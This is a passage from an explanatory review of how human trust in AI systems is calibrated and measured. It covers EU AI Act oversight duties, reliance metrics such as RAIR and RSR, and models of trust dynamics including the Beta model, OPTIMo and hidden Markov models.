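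Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to someone whose work needs several right answers in a row. A new user also learns little from trying a task once and seeing it succeed.

The errors were irregular, and visual perception accounted for 73% of them. Giving models more time to reason also helped far less with images than with text. Users should therefore trust a model less with photographs than its overall score suggests, and could trust it more with text.

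These percentages do not apply to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they preferred failures that would look absurd, so the models probably fail less often on an average easy task. More generally, a single-try score can make models look almost perfect even when their consistency differs a good deal. The five best models' single-try scores spanned two percentage points, while their consistency scores spanned about twelve, from 80.5% to 92.4%. Both software and people would misjudge reliability if they used the single-try score to estimate it.

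### What a fixed assessment does well

A fixed assessment lets buyers compare systems. A hospital choosing between two AI systems for reading scans needs results on the same images under the same conditions, which the experiences of each product's current users could not provide. Kelly and colleagues' criticism of ordinary benchmarks is itself based on a benchmark, and a better benchmark would measure consistency as well as accuracy.

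A fixed framework can also set a minimum standard. Trust calibration alone does not protect people from a bad system, since an analyst who knows that a model is right 55% of the time and trusts it accordingly is perfectly calibrated but still has a poor model. Liebherr and colleagues object that users should not have to bear the burden of understanding complex systems, and suggest that developers and the organisations that deploy AI could ensure that only reliable systems reach users. A bank customer whose payment an AI blocks has no chance to learn how the model behaves, and has to depend on someone else to check it.

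There are good reasons to keep certificates and benchmarks, but none of them supports using last year's certificate to decide how far to trust today's output. After an accident, investigators need a record of what the developer tested, what it promised and which version was running. If a standard changed continually, it would be hard to decide whether anyone had broken it. Monitoring also needs a fixed record, because nobody can show that a model has become worse without knowing how good it was before.

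### Are the rules really static?

Official frameworks list principles, but they also cover AI systems in use. NIST's voluntary framework describes how organisations should manage risk over a system's life, including by monitoring it in operation and collecting feedback from users. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on those who make and deploy "high-risk" AI while it is in use. This category covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products already regulated by other laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

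| Article | Main duty during use | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them and intervene | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend use if it presents a serious risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
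| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 72 kept its original date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as in force for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that providers must still have a monitoring system and plan, but the European Commission will now issue guidance and a template instead of a binding format. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to do so.

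The monitoring duty may have little effect before then. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the later dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a hiring system that a company sells today would be exempt from all three articles, including Article 72, until its developers redesign it significantly after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

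This exemption is static, in that it ends when the design changes significantly but not when the cases or the users change. But the bank's alarm went from 69% right to 16% right with no change in design. These rules probably wouldn't cover a bank's fraud detector anyway, because the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring systems it classes as high-risk.

The duties also concern the system much more than the user's trust. *Article 14* addresses trust in one respect, by requiring providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness does not ensure good reliance, as Skitka's students showed when they followed the aid even though their gauges contradicted it. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that an awareness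 requirement is hard to enforce. A warning in the provider's manual does not change how many cases an employer requires an analyst to clear in an hour.

The Act's rule on training is similarly loose. Providers and deployers must help their staff understand AI, taking into account each person's knowledge and experience, but the European Union amended the rule to make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. None of these duties requires anyone to measure whether users' trust matches the system's performance.

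Aviation guidance comes closer. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the explanations that developers and certifiers need from operational explainability, which means giving useful explanations to people working with the system, such as pilots. EASA says manufacturers should choose the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and users' general trust in the system. They should also time explanations according to urgency and let the user ask for more. A pilot with ten seconds to avoid another aircraft might get a one-line reason, with the rest available after landing.

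EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and to alert the user when they do not. These objectives allow for variation in the cases and the user, although manufacturers fix most of the responses at the design stage. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

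### Frameworks that allow for change

Several frameworks treat trust as something organisations must maintain during use. McGrath and colleagues' CHAI-T framework borrows a model from research on human teams, in which inputs lead to outputs, which become inputs to the next round. The inputs are the characteristics of the person, the AI and the setting. Team processes, such as planning, coordinating and checking each other's work for errors, turn these into trust and results.

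Each round is a performance episode, a stretch of work with a goal and some feedback at the end. For the fraud team, an episode might start with an alert and end when an investigator establishes whether the payment was fraudulent. The outcome affects how far the analyst trusts the next alert and how closely they check it. An explanation may build trust in the first episodes but contribute little after several hundred, and CHAI-T can accommodate that change.

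McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found more than 470 factors that might affect trust in AI. They suggest that researchers profile the particular team, its tasks and its goals, and then test which factors matter there, rather than use one list of causes for all systems. They report no test of this proposed framework. It would help the bank decide what to record after each alert, but it contains no equation that predicts how much trust will change.

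Liebherr and colleagues separate what an organisation can assess once for many people from what it must assess for each person. They define trust, trustworthiness and calibration for a given user, system and scenario. On their account, trust belongs to the individual, while trustworthiness is objective and can generalise to a group. A certifier could therefore test the fraud model once for a whole department, but the result would not show that the analysts' trust was well calibrated.

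This division works only when everyone in the group has the same requirements, because trustworthiness under this definition depends on those requirements. An investigator may want the alarm to miss as little fraud as possible, while a customer service manager wants few honest customers blocked. The same alarm could be trustworthy for one and not for the other. The definition also explains why the alarm failed in the earlier example. If at least half of alerts must be right, the alarm meets that requirement when the fraud rate is 20% and fails it when the rate is 2%, so its trustworthiness changes with the fraud rate even though the software stays the same.

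They suggest that a system could show its trustworthiness more openly to people who start with low trust and explain less as their trust grows. This would save experienced users time. But it could also make matters worse for people who trust the system too much, since they would get the fewest explanations. To avoid this, the system would need to estimate both its own trustworthiness in the current scenario and the user's trust.

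The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues proposed in 2025, grades the evidence behind a system on five dimensions: transparency, safety and security, usability, how well developers have characterised performance, and how well they have measured bias and robustness. Users see the grades alongside the system's performance figures. For example, two fraud models might both be 92% accurate, one tested only on old card payments and the other on recent payments of every type. The grades would give an analyst a reason to trust the second figure more.

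Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrated the model on ChatGPT, used for high-stakes questions in nuclear science, and on an ensemble of models that classifies the sources of seismic events. These demonstrations show that people can apply the grades to very different systems, but not that seeing the grades helps users calibrate their trust. The grades also describe a system only as it was when graded, so someone has to review them when the developers release a new version or the bank applies the system to a new kind of payment.

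## How can trust be measured while work goes on?

To keep track of its users' trust, an organisation has to measure it repeatedly, preferably without slowing the work. Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use, and most of them also measure something other than trust.

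### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and average all 12.

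McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on 270 people, who each read about an AI application that had performed well or badly. For an assistant that recommends phone plans, average trust was 5.03 after a good performance and 3.38 after a bad one. Across three applications, a model that included the system's performance explained 35–64% of the variation in people's intention to use the system, and adding the trust scores raised this to 73–88%. But the participants had only read about the systems, and people who intend to use a system may not rely on it.

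A single score also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested this with 1,485 people and found that two separate dimensions fitted the answers better. With a single score, someone who gives every statement a 6, finding the system both reliable and suspicious, scores 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who gives every statement a 4, perhaps because they have no opinion. The National Academies also suggest measuring distrust separately when people and AI work closely together.

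Twelve questions are too many to answer after every payment, and Kohn and colleagues warn that answers given at the end of a task depend on memory. McGrath and colleagues offer a version with three statements. Another method asks people only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This interrupts them very little, but it doesn't measure how much they trust the system, so researchers have to ask often. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure was a question researchers had written themselves, which makes results hard to compare. They recommend taking short questions from a tested scale instead.

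A trust rating given after a single case may mostly record whether the AI's answer looked right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma to 418 people in the UK. After each prediction, participants rated how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but they struggled to tell the three apart. The choice of measure also affected the conclusions, because telling people about the model's limitations reliably affected calibration in the ratings after each case but not in a general trust questionnaire.

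People's reports also predict their behaviour only partly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how far people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the reports accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

### Recording what people do

Software can record behaviour in every case without asking questions, but the behaviour is hard to interpret. Kohn and colleagues describe what several behaviours are usually taken to mean, though each could have other causes.

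| Behaviour | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | Trust | Heavy workload; no means of checking |
| Decides quickly whether to accept | Trust | An easy case; a deadline |
| Reacts slowly when automation fails | Trust, because the person had stopped watching | Another task needed attention |
| Checks the AI's answer | Distrust | Spare time |
| Takes over by hand | Distrust | High stakes; confidence in their own skill |

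Speed is especially hard to interpret because a quick decision and a slow reaction can both count as signs of trust. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on reaction times and note that some researchers advise caution in using them.

An analyst who accepts 70% of fraud warnings in a normal week might accept 90% when the queue doubles, even if their trust in the warnings has not changed. Comparing weeks with similar workloads would rule out workload as the cause, but acceptance also depends on the analyst's options. An analyst who cannot open the customer's records cannot check a warning, and one who must justify each rejection in writing has a reason to accept. An organisation therefore needs to record the workload and the available options along with the decisions.

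A log of responses to warnings also misses how people behave when the system gives no warning. Some researchers call leaving the system alone in those cases "reliance", and call acting on a warning "compliance". An analyst who never opens a payment that the model has cleared is depending on it heavily, but the log would not show this.

### Reading the body

People directing a rescue cannot stop to answer questions, so *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating trust from sensors. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's, and an eye tracker records where a person looks. Once in place, the sensors produce a continuous signal without interrupting anyone.

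These signals indicate trust only indirectly. Fernando and colleagues propose using them to estimate workload, stress and emotion, and then estimating trust from those. But a firefighter's heart rate may rise either because the AI has suggested a strange route or because of the danger from the fire. Kohn and colleagues' guide accordingly links heart rate and skin conductance to perceived risk as well as to trust.

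The timing of changes in arousal could help measure trust. Fernando and colleagues suggest that a jump just after the AI acts may show confusion or concern. But a correct warning of a gas leak would also raise the pulse of someone who trusts the AI completely. Their framework is a proposal that they have not tested in an experiment. A convincing test would have to vary the danger and the AI's reliability independently.

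Eye tracking is easier to interpret because it can show whether an analyst looked at the payment history before accepting a warning, though not why they looked. EEG may be more useful for measuring workload than trust. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG in a laboratory experiment on how workload affects reliance. A physiological signal used this way could help distinguish an overloaded analyst from a trusting one.

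### Measuring appropriate reliance

Even a perfect reading of someone's trust would not show whether the system deserved it. Measures of appropriate reliance compare decisions with the right answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person decide alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

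- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person changes to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the example of 30 disagreements, the cautious analyst has a RAIR of 12/20 and an RSR of 6/10, or 60% for both. The trusting analyst has a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 20%. Someone who switches at random in a share *r* of cases would average *r* on RAIR and 1 − *r* on RSR, for a total of 100%. With two possible answers, any excess over 100% therefore measures discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. The excess is 20 points for the cautious analyst and 10 for the trusting one.

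This calculation changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, choosing the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it most.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
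| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Excess over 100% | 1.5 points | 8.3 points |

The first group switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Its RSR was high mainly because its members seldom switched at all, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong a little better, though the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

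RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions, which a single combined score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

The share of appropriate decisions can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right in three cases out of four, so following all advice 4 percentage points more often, right or wrong, would have raised the share by 2 points. Adding explanations raised it by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no evidence that the effect differed between right and wrong advice.

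### Separating the amount of reliance from its placement

RAIR and RSR describe behaviour but do not show how much each kind of error costs. The framework by Guo and colleagues does this with three scores:

- *R* is the expected score of an ideal person who chooses between their own answer and the AI's, making the best use of the available information.
- *R*ᵐ is the expected score of an ideal person who must follow the AI as often as the real person does.
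- *B* is the real person's score.

The loss from relying too much or too little is *R* − *R*ᵐ, and the loss from poor discrimination is *R*ᵐ − *B*. The score can be an amount of money, so the method can give more weight to more harmful errors.

If the available information is enough to tell who is right, the cautious analyst's scores are 30 for *R*, 26 for *R*ᵐ and 18 for *B*. As already described, 4 cases are lost through the amount of reliance (*R* − *R*ᵐ) and 8 through discrimination (*R*ᵐ − *B*).

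Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sets of answers. Always following the AI would get 20 cases right, so the largest possible gain is 10 cases, and the losses become 0.4 and 0.8. They add up to more than 1 because the analyst did worse than someone who always follows the AI. Adding cases where the analyst and the AI agreed would not change the losses, because those cases add the same amount to every score.

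The assumption that the information reveals who is right matters a great deal. Suppose instead that it reveals only whether each disagreement concerns a card payment or an invoice. The AI is right in 14 of the 15 disagreements about card payments and 6 of the 15 about invoices. The ideal person then switches to the AI's answer on every card payment, keeps their own on every invoice, and expects to get 23 of the 30 right.

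| Cases out of 30 | Cautious, full information | Trusting, full information | Cautious, payment type only | Trusting, payment type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal person (*R*) | 30 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Ideal person with the same number of switches (*R*ᵐ) | 26 | 24 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Real person (*B*) | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Lost through the amount of reliance | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Lost through discrimination | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

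The cautious analyst behaves the same way in both columns, but the conclusion about their reliance on the AI differs. The ideal person with full information switches 20 times, so by that standard the analyst relies on the AI too little. With only the payment type, the ideal person switches 15 times, which makes the analyst's reliance very slightly too high.

In most experiments each case is a unique text or picture, so researchers cannot tell exactly how much the information reveals. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the ideal score. For the upper limit, they assume the answer can be known in every case, which is also the assumption behind the figure of 26. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check that the pattern holds in data they had set aside.

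Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that trusting it a little less would have done almost nothing for their scores. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and the result held with both ways of estimating the ideal.

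### When the right answer comes late or never

All these measures of appropriate reliance require knowing the right answer, which workplaces often learn for only some cases. Suppose the fraud model flags all 30 disputed payments and the cautious analyst at first thinks they are honest. The analyst then changes their mind about 16 and blocks them, and the bank investigates only blocked payments. It finds that 12 of the 16 were fraudulent, but it misses the 8 frauds among the 14 released payments unless a customer complains. The bank cannot calculate RAIR without those 8 cases, or RSR without the 6 honest payments that the analyst rightly released. The model also appears to be right in 75% of disagreements (12 of 16), when the true figure is 67% (20 of 30).

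Investigating a random sample of released payments would fill this gap, but it would take investigators' time and would not remove the delay. If a fraud is discovered two months later, the result describes how the analyst relied on the model two months ago, and both the analyst and the model may have changed since. A running system can use an estimate of its own reliability instead of the right answer, but any error in that estimate becomes an error in the measure.

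Small samples make these ratios imprecise even when every correct answer is known. The cautious analyst's RAIR of 60% comes from only 20 cases, so their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If the analyst and the model disagree on one payment in ten, collecting 30 disagreements takes 300 payments. The ratios can therefore describe a department's reliance over a month, but not how one person's reliance changes during an afternoon.

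Calculating RAIR and RSR also requires the person's first answer, and collecting it takes extra time and may change the behaviour under study. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. An experiment designed this way could therefore understate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's answer is shown from the start. However, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted rearrests before seeing the AI's advice and people who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues think that result should be re-examined.

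Some advice can't be checked against a right answer, even later. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines which AI advisers people choose for personal and moral questions when the advisers' decisions and reasoning match their own to different degrees. Such a study can show what attracts people to an adviser, but over-reliance has no clear meaning for these questions.

### Incompatible measures

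Researchers have not settled on one way to measure trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust, none of which was a field study. Sixteen used Jian and colleagues' scale, 18 measured how far reliance departed from an ideal, and only a handful used physiological signals.

The most common test of calibration was whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure. People who rated their trust in a 90% accurate system at 85 and in a 60% accurate one at 80 would pass, even if they accepted nearly all the output of both.

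Raees and Papangelis found similar disagreement in 22 more recent studies of appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR and RSR or similar measures. Another ten took a "traditional" view, counting every case where both the AI and the person's final answer were wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The remaining two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

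These choices can completely change the results. Suppose the cautious analyst and the AI agree on 70 payments, besides the 30 disagreements, and are both right on 63 of these and both wrong on 7.

| Cautious analyst | Disagreements only | All 100 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 4/10 = 40% | 11/17 = 65% |
| Under-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 8/83 = 10% |

The first column describes someone who errs equally in both directions, and the second describes someone who relies on the AI far too much. A reader who compared two published over-reliance rates without checking how each was counted could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the AI's design.

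Other reviews report the same lack of agreement. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, point to a lack of standard protocols, and a review co-written by Jonker and Tielman notes that there is no single definition of appropriate trust. The evidence is also limited, since 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Most calculated fixed scores, and few tracked how a person's reliance developed over time.

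## Which models predict trust from one interaction to the next?

A model of trust dynamics predicts a person's trust after an interaction from their trust before it and what happened during it. A rating or a log of decisions shows their trust only at one moment. With a good model, a bank could ask its analysts for an occasional rating and calculate their trust between ratings.

These models should reproduce three patterns found in experiments: failures affect trust more than successes do, recent events affect it more than older ones, and trust stabilizes with experience.

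### Smoothing rules

A smoothing rule moves trust part of the way towards the latest outcome. If *T* is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, a success raises it by *a*(1 − *T*) and a failure lowers it by *bT*. Researchers fit *a* and *b* to people's trust ratings, and *b* is larger than *a* if failures affect trust more than successes do. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, one failure lowers trust from 0.71 to 0.50, and it takes six successes to raise it above 0.71 again.

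Each new case reduces the influence of all earlier ones. After 20 successes in a row, only 12% of an earlier failure's effect remains. But trust never settles under this rule. When trust is at 0.71, a failure lowers it by 0.21, whether it is the user's tenth case or ten-thousandth.

Lee and Moray's equation for trust in the simulated plant is a close relative, and predicts trust from its previous value, the plant's performance and any faults. Hu and colleagues published a more elaborate rule in 2018, which Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adapted for advice from AI:

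change in trust = *c*₁(*E* − *T*) + *c*₂(*A* − *T*) + *c*₃(*O* − *T*)

Here *E* is a score for the latest experience, *A* is a running average of the person's past trust, and *O* is a level that depends on their background. The average moves trust back towards its usual level after one unusual case. Because of the background term, two people with the same experiences can end up with different levels of trust.

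### The Beta model

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang's model, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, uses two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds *w*_f to β. Predicted trust is α / (α + β). The starting values represent what the person expected before using the system.

Suppose a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. The table compares a new user with one who has the same trust but ten times as much experience.

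| | New user (α, β) | Trust | Experienced user (α, β) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 2 | 0.714 | 50, 20 | 0.714 |
| After one failure | 5, 5 | 0.500 | 50, 23 | 0.685 |
| After seven successes | 12, 5 | 0.706 | 57, 23 | 0.713 |
| After eight successes | 13, 5 | 0.722 | 58, 23 | 0.716 |

The failure lowers the new user's trust far more than the experienced user's. Both still need eight successes to exceed their previous level of trust, because each success raises the experienced user's trust by less.

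The relative effect of failures and successes depends on the level of trust as well as on the weights. A success would have raised the new user's trust by 0.036, a sixth of the drop the failure caused, although a failure has only three times the weight of a success. Another success changes little when trust is high. For a sceptic who starts with α at 2 and β at 5, a success and a failure each move trust by about 0.09.

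If the system is right in a constant share *r* of cases, trust settles at *rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f). With these weights, trust settles at 0.75 for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 0.50 for one that is right 75% of the time. The smoothing rule above has the same long-run averages, because its failures also count three times as much as its successes, but under that rule trust keeps fluctuating around the average.

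The two models' predictions differ sharply when the system changes. Suppose the new user sees 100 cases with 90 successes, and then an update makes the system right only half the time. After 20 more cases, the Beta model predicts that trust has fallen from 0.75 to 0.63, while the smoothing rule predicts that it has fallen to about 0.26. Guo and Yang assume that reliability stays constant, so their model is not meant to cover this situation. Multiplying α and β by a number slightly below 1 before each case would gradually reduce the influence of old experience, but it would add another value to fit.

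The model is named after the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, each defined by two numbers, α and β. The curve allows a person's rating to differ somewhat from the predicted average. When α is 5 and β is 2, ratings should typically fall within about 0.16 of that average, and when they are 50 and 20, within about 0.05. The values of α and β therefore determine both how slowly trust changes and how consistent a person's ratings are, although these could be separate traits.

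Guo and Yang first estimate the two starting totals and the two weights for each earlier user. For a new user, they choose values that fit the person's ratings so far, favouring those that were common among earlier users. This lets the model make sensible predictions from only a few ratings.

Thirty-nine people supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. To predict each person's trust, the Beta model learned from the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.072 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation. The Beta model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials.

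These results show that the model can estimate trust between ratings, but it is hard to judge how much of its accuracy comes from its equations. Guo and Yang did not test the simplest alternative, assuming that trust stays at the last reported rating. That guess would be hard to improve on for people whose trust has settled.

A later extension, *TIP* (2023), includes the influence of teammates. A person who hears how much a teammate trusts a robot compares this with their own trust and updates α and β without having used the robot. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number.

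### Inferring trust from takeovers

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, which, unlike smoothing rules and the Beta model, uses a person's actions as evidence about their trust. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), Xu tested it on 21 robotics researchers supervising a simulated drone that used its camera to follow roads, coastlines and forest paths. The researchers could take over the steering at any time. They rated their trust after each of ten sessions, and during sessions they pressed buttons to report whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

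OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer updates at each time step. It treats trust as uncertain, with a probability for each of 300 possible levels, and revises these probabilities in two steps every three seconds.

The first step predicts trust from the drone's performance:

expected trust = *T* + *w*₀ + *w*₁*p* + *w*₂(*p* − *p*′)

Here *T* is the previous level, *p* is performance in the latest three seconds (1 if nothing failed), and *p*′ is performance in the three seconds before. The model adds random variation to this value and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

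The second step corrects the prediction using what the supervisor did. The probability of a takeover is

*S*(*v*₀ + *v*₁*T* + *v*₂Δ*T* + *v*₃*e*)

where *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Δ*T* is the latest change in trust, and *e* is 1 if the supervisor had an outside reason to steer, such as switching to a different road. If the supervisor takes over for no outside reason, levels of trust at which this was unlikely lose probability. Button presses and ratings provide further corrections when they are available.

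Xu fitted ten values separately for each person. In the model fitted to one participant, trust rises by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance. It falls by 0.0118 when a failure begins and by 0.0089 for every three seconds that the failure continues. A small drop in trust can make this person much more likely to take over. The predicted chance is 9% when trust is steady at 0.85 and 99.6% when it is steady at 0.80.

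Xu fitted each person's model to their first five sessions and tested it on the last five. OPTIMo's typical error in predicting trust ratings was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. Versions of Lee and Moray's equation fitted to each individual had errors of 0.27 and 0.32, but a single version fitted to all participants together had an error of 0.14. Five ratings are probably too few to fit a separate equation for each person unless the model has other evidence, such as takeovers, or uses data from earlier users, as the Beta model does.

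Guo and Yang also ran OPTIMo on their drone data, where its error was 0.139, almost twice the Beta model's. To give all the models the same inputs, they removed everything except the drones' performance. The comparison therefore tests how OPTIMo updates trust after a success or failure, but leaves out its main advantage. It also shows a weakness in those updates. They do not shrink with experience, so OPTIMo's predicted trust does not settle as trust did for most of their participants.

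Other researchers have built on this approach. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's equation so that the trust estimate reflects the person's performance as well as the robot's. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a similar rule for a robot that clears a table, but the change in trust depends on the event. For example, the robot succeeding with a plastic bottle can change trust by a different amount than the person taking over with a wine glass.

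### Hidden states of trust

Li, Lu and Yin's model replaces the scale with a few distinct states. It is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of several states that nobody can observe. The person may move to another state after each case, and each state makes some behaviour more likely. The model consists of three sets of probabilities:

- P(*z*₁ | *x*₁, *o*) gives the person's state *z* at the start, based on the first case *x* and their background *o*.
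- P(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁) gives their next state, based on their previous state, the current case and the previous result *e*, which records whether the AI was right and whether they accepted its advice.
- P(accept | *z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁) gives the chance that they accept the AI's advice now.

The case *x* includes the stakes. Li and colleagues had 245 people judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases. Participants gained 10 points for each right decision. For each wrong one, they lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other. They learned the result after every case.

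The model fitted the data best with three states. When Li and colleagues tested it on people it had not been trained on, it predicted individual decisions better than all the alternatives, including general machine learning methods and a model of how people weigh benefits against drawbacks. The adapted smoothing rule sometimes did as well at predicting how many people would accept the advice on each case, but was significantly worse at predicting which people would.

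The model's predictions became significantly worse when Li and colleagues removed either the previous result's effect on trust or its direct effect on the decision. The stakes and the features of the case mattered less, and seemed to affect decisions mainly through trust. Higher stakes made people slightly more likely to stay in the same state.

Some of the fitted probabilities are hard to reconcile with the idea that the states represent trust. As expected, people in the high state who had just accepted advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice was right than if it was wrong. But people in the low state who had just accepted advice were 19 points more likely to leave that state if the advice was wrong, even though following bad advice should not increase trust. The estimate may be unreliable, since people in the low state seldom accept advice, or the states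 may combine trust with something else. Li and colleagues named the states only after fitting the model, based on how often people in each one accepted advice.

### What the models can represent

| | Smoothing rule | Beta model | OPTIMo | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of trust | One number | A curve around an average | Probabilities across a scale | One of three hidden states |
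| Evidence from the person | Ratings, to fit the rule | Ratings | Takeovers, button presses, ratings | Accepting or rejecting advice |
| Failures can weigh more | Yes, with separate rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes shrink with experience | No | Yes | No | No |
| Differences between people | Can fit each person | Fits each person, helped by earlier users | Fits each person | Background affects the starting state |
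| What researchers tested | Ratings and decisions | Ratings | Ratings, takeovers and button presses | Decisions |

As the last row shows, nobody can rank the models by their published results. An error of 0.072 in predicting ratings can't be compared with a score for predicting decisions, and even errors on the same scale depend on the task and how often people reported their trust.

In all four models, the system affects trust mainly by being right or wrong. Real systems also make choices that could affect trust, such as when to ask for help. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) criticised ordinary hidden Markov models for leaving out the effects of a system's own actions. It instead uses a partially observable Markov decision process, which models those actions as well as the hidden states so that a system can choose, for example, how much information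 to show.

*When To Seek Help* (2024) adds the system's actions to a hidden Markov model. A robot collects objects under human supervision and can either try alone or ask for help. The supervisor's trust is either high or low, and the chance that it changes depends on the robot's choice, the difficulty of the task and the outcome. The model can therefore represent a robot losing trust by failing alone at a difficult task when asking for help might have preserved it.

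### Trust, self-confidence and habit

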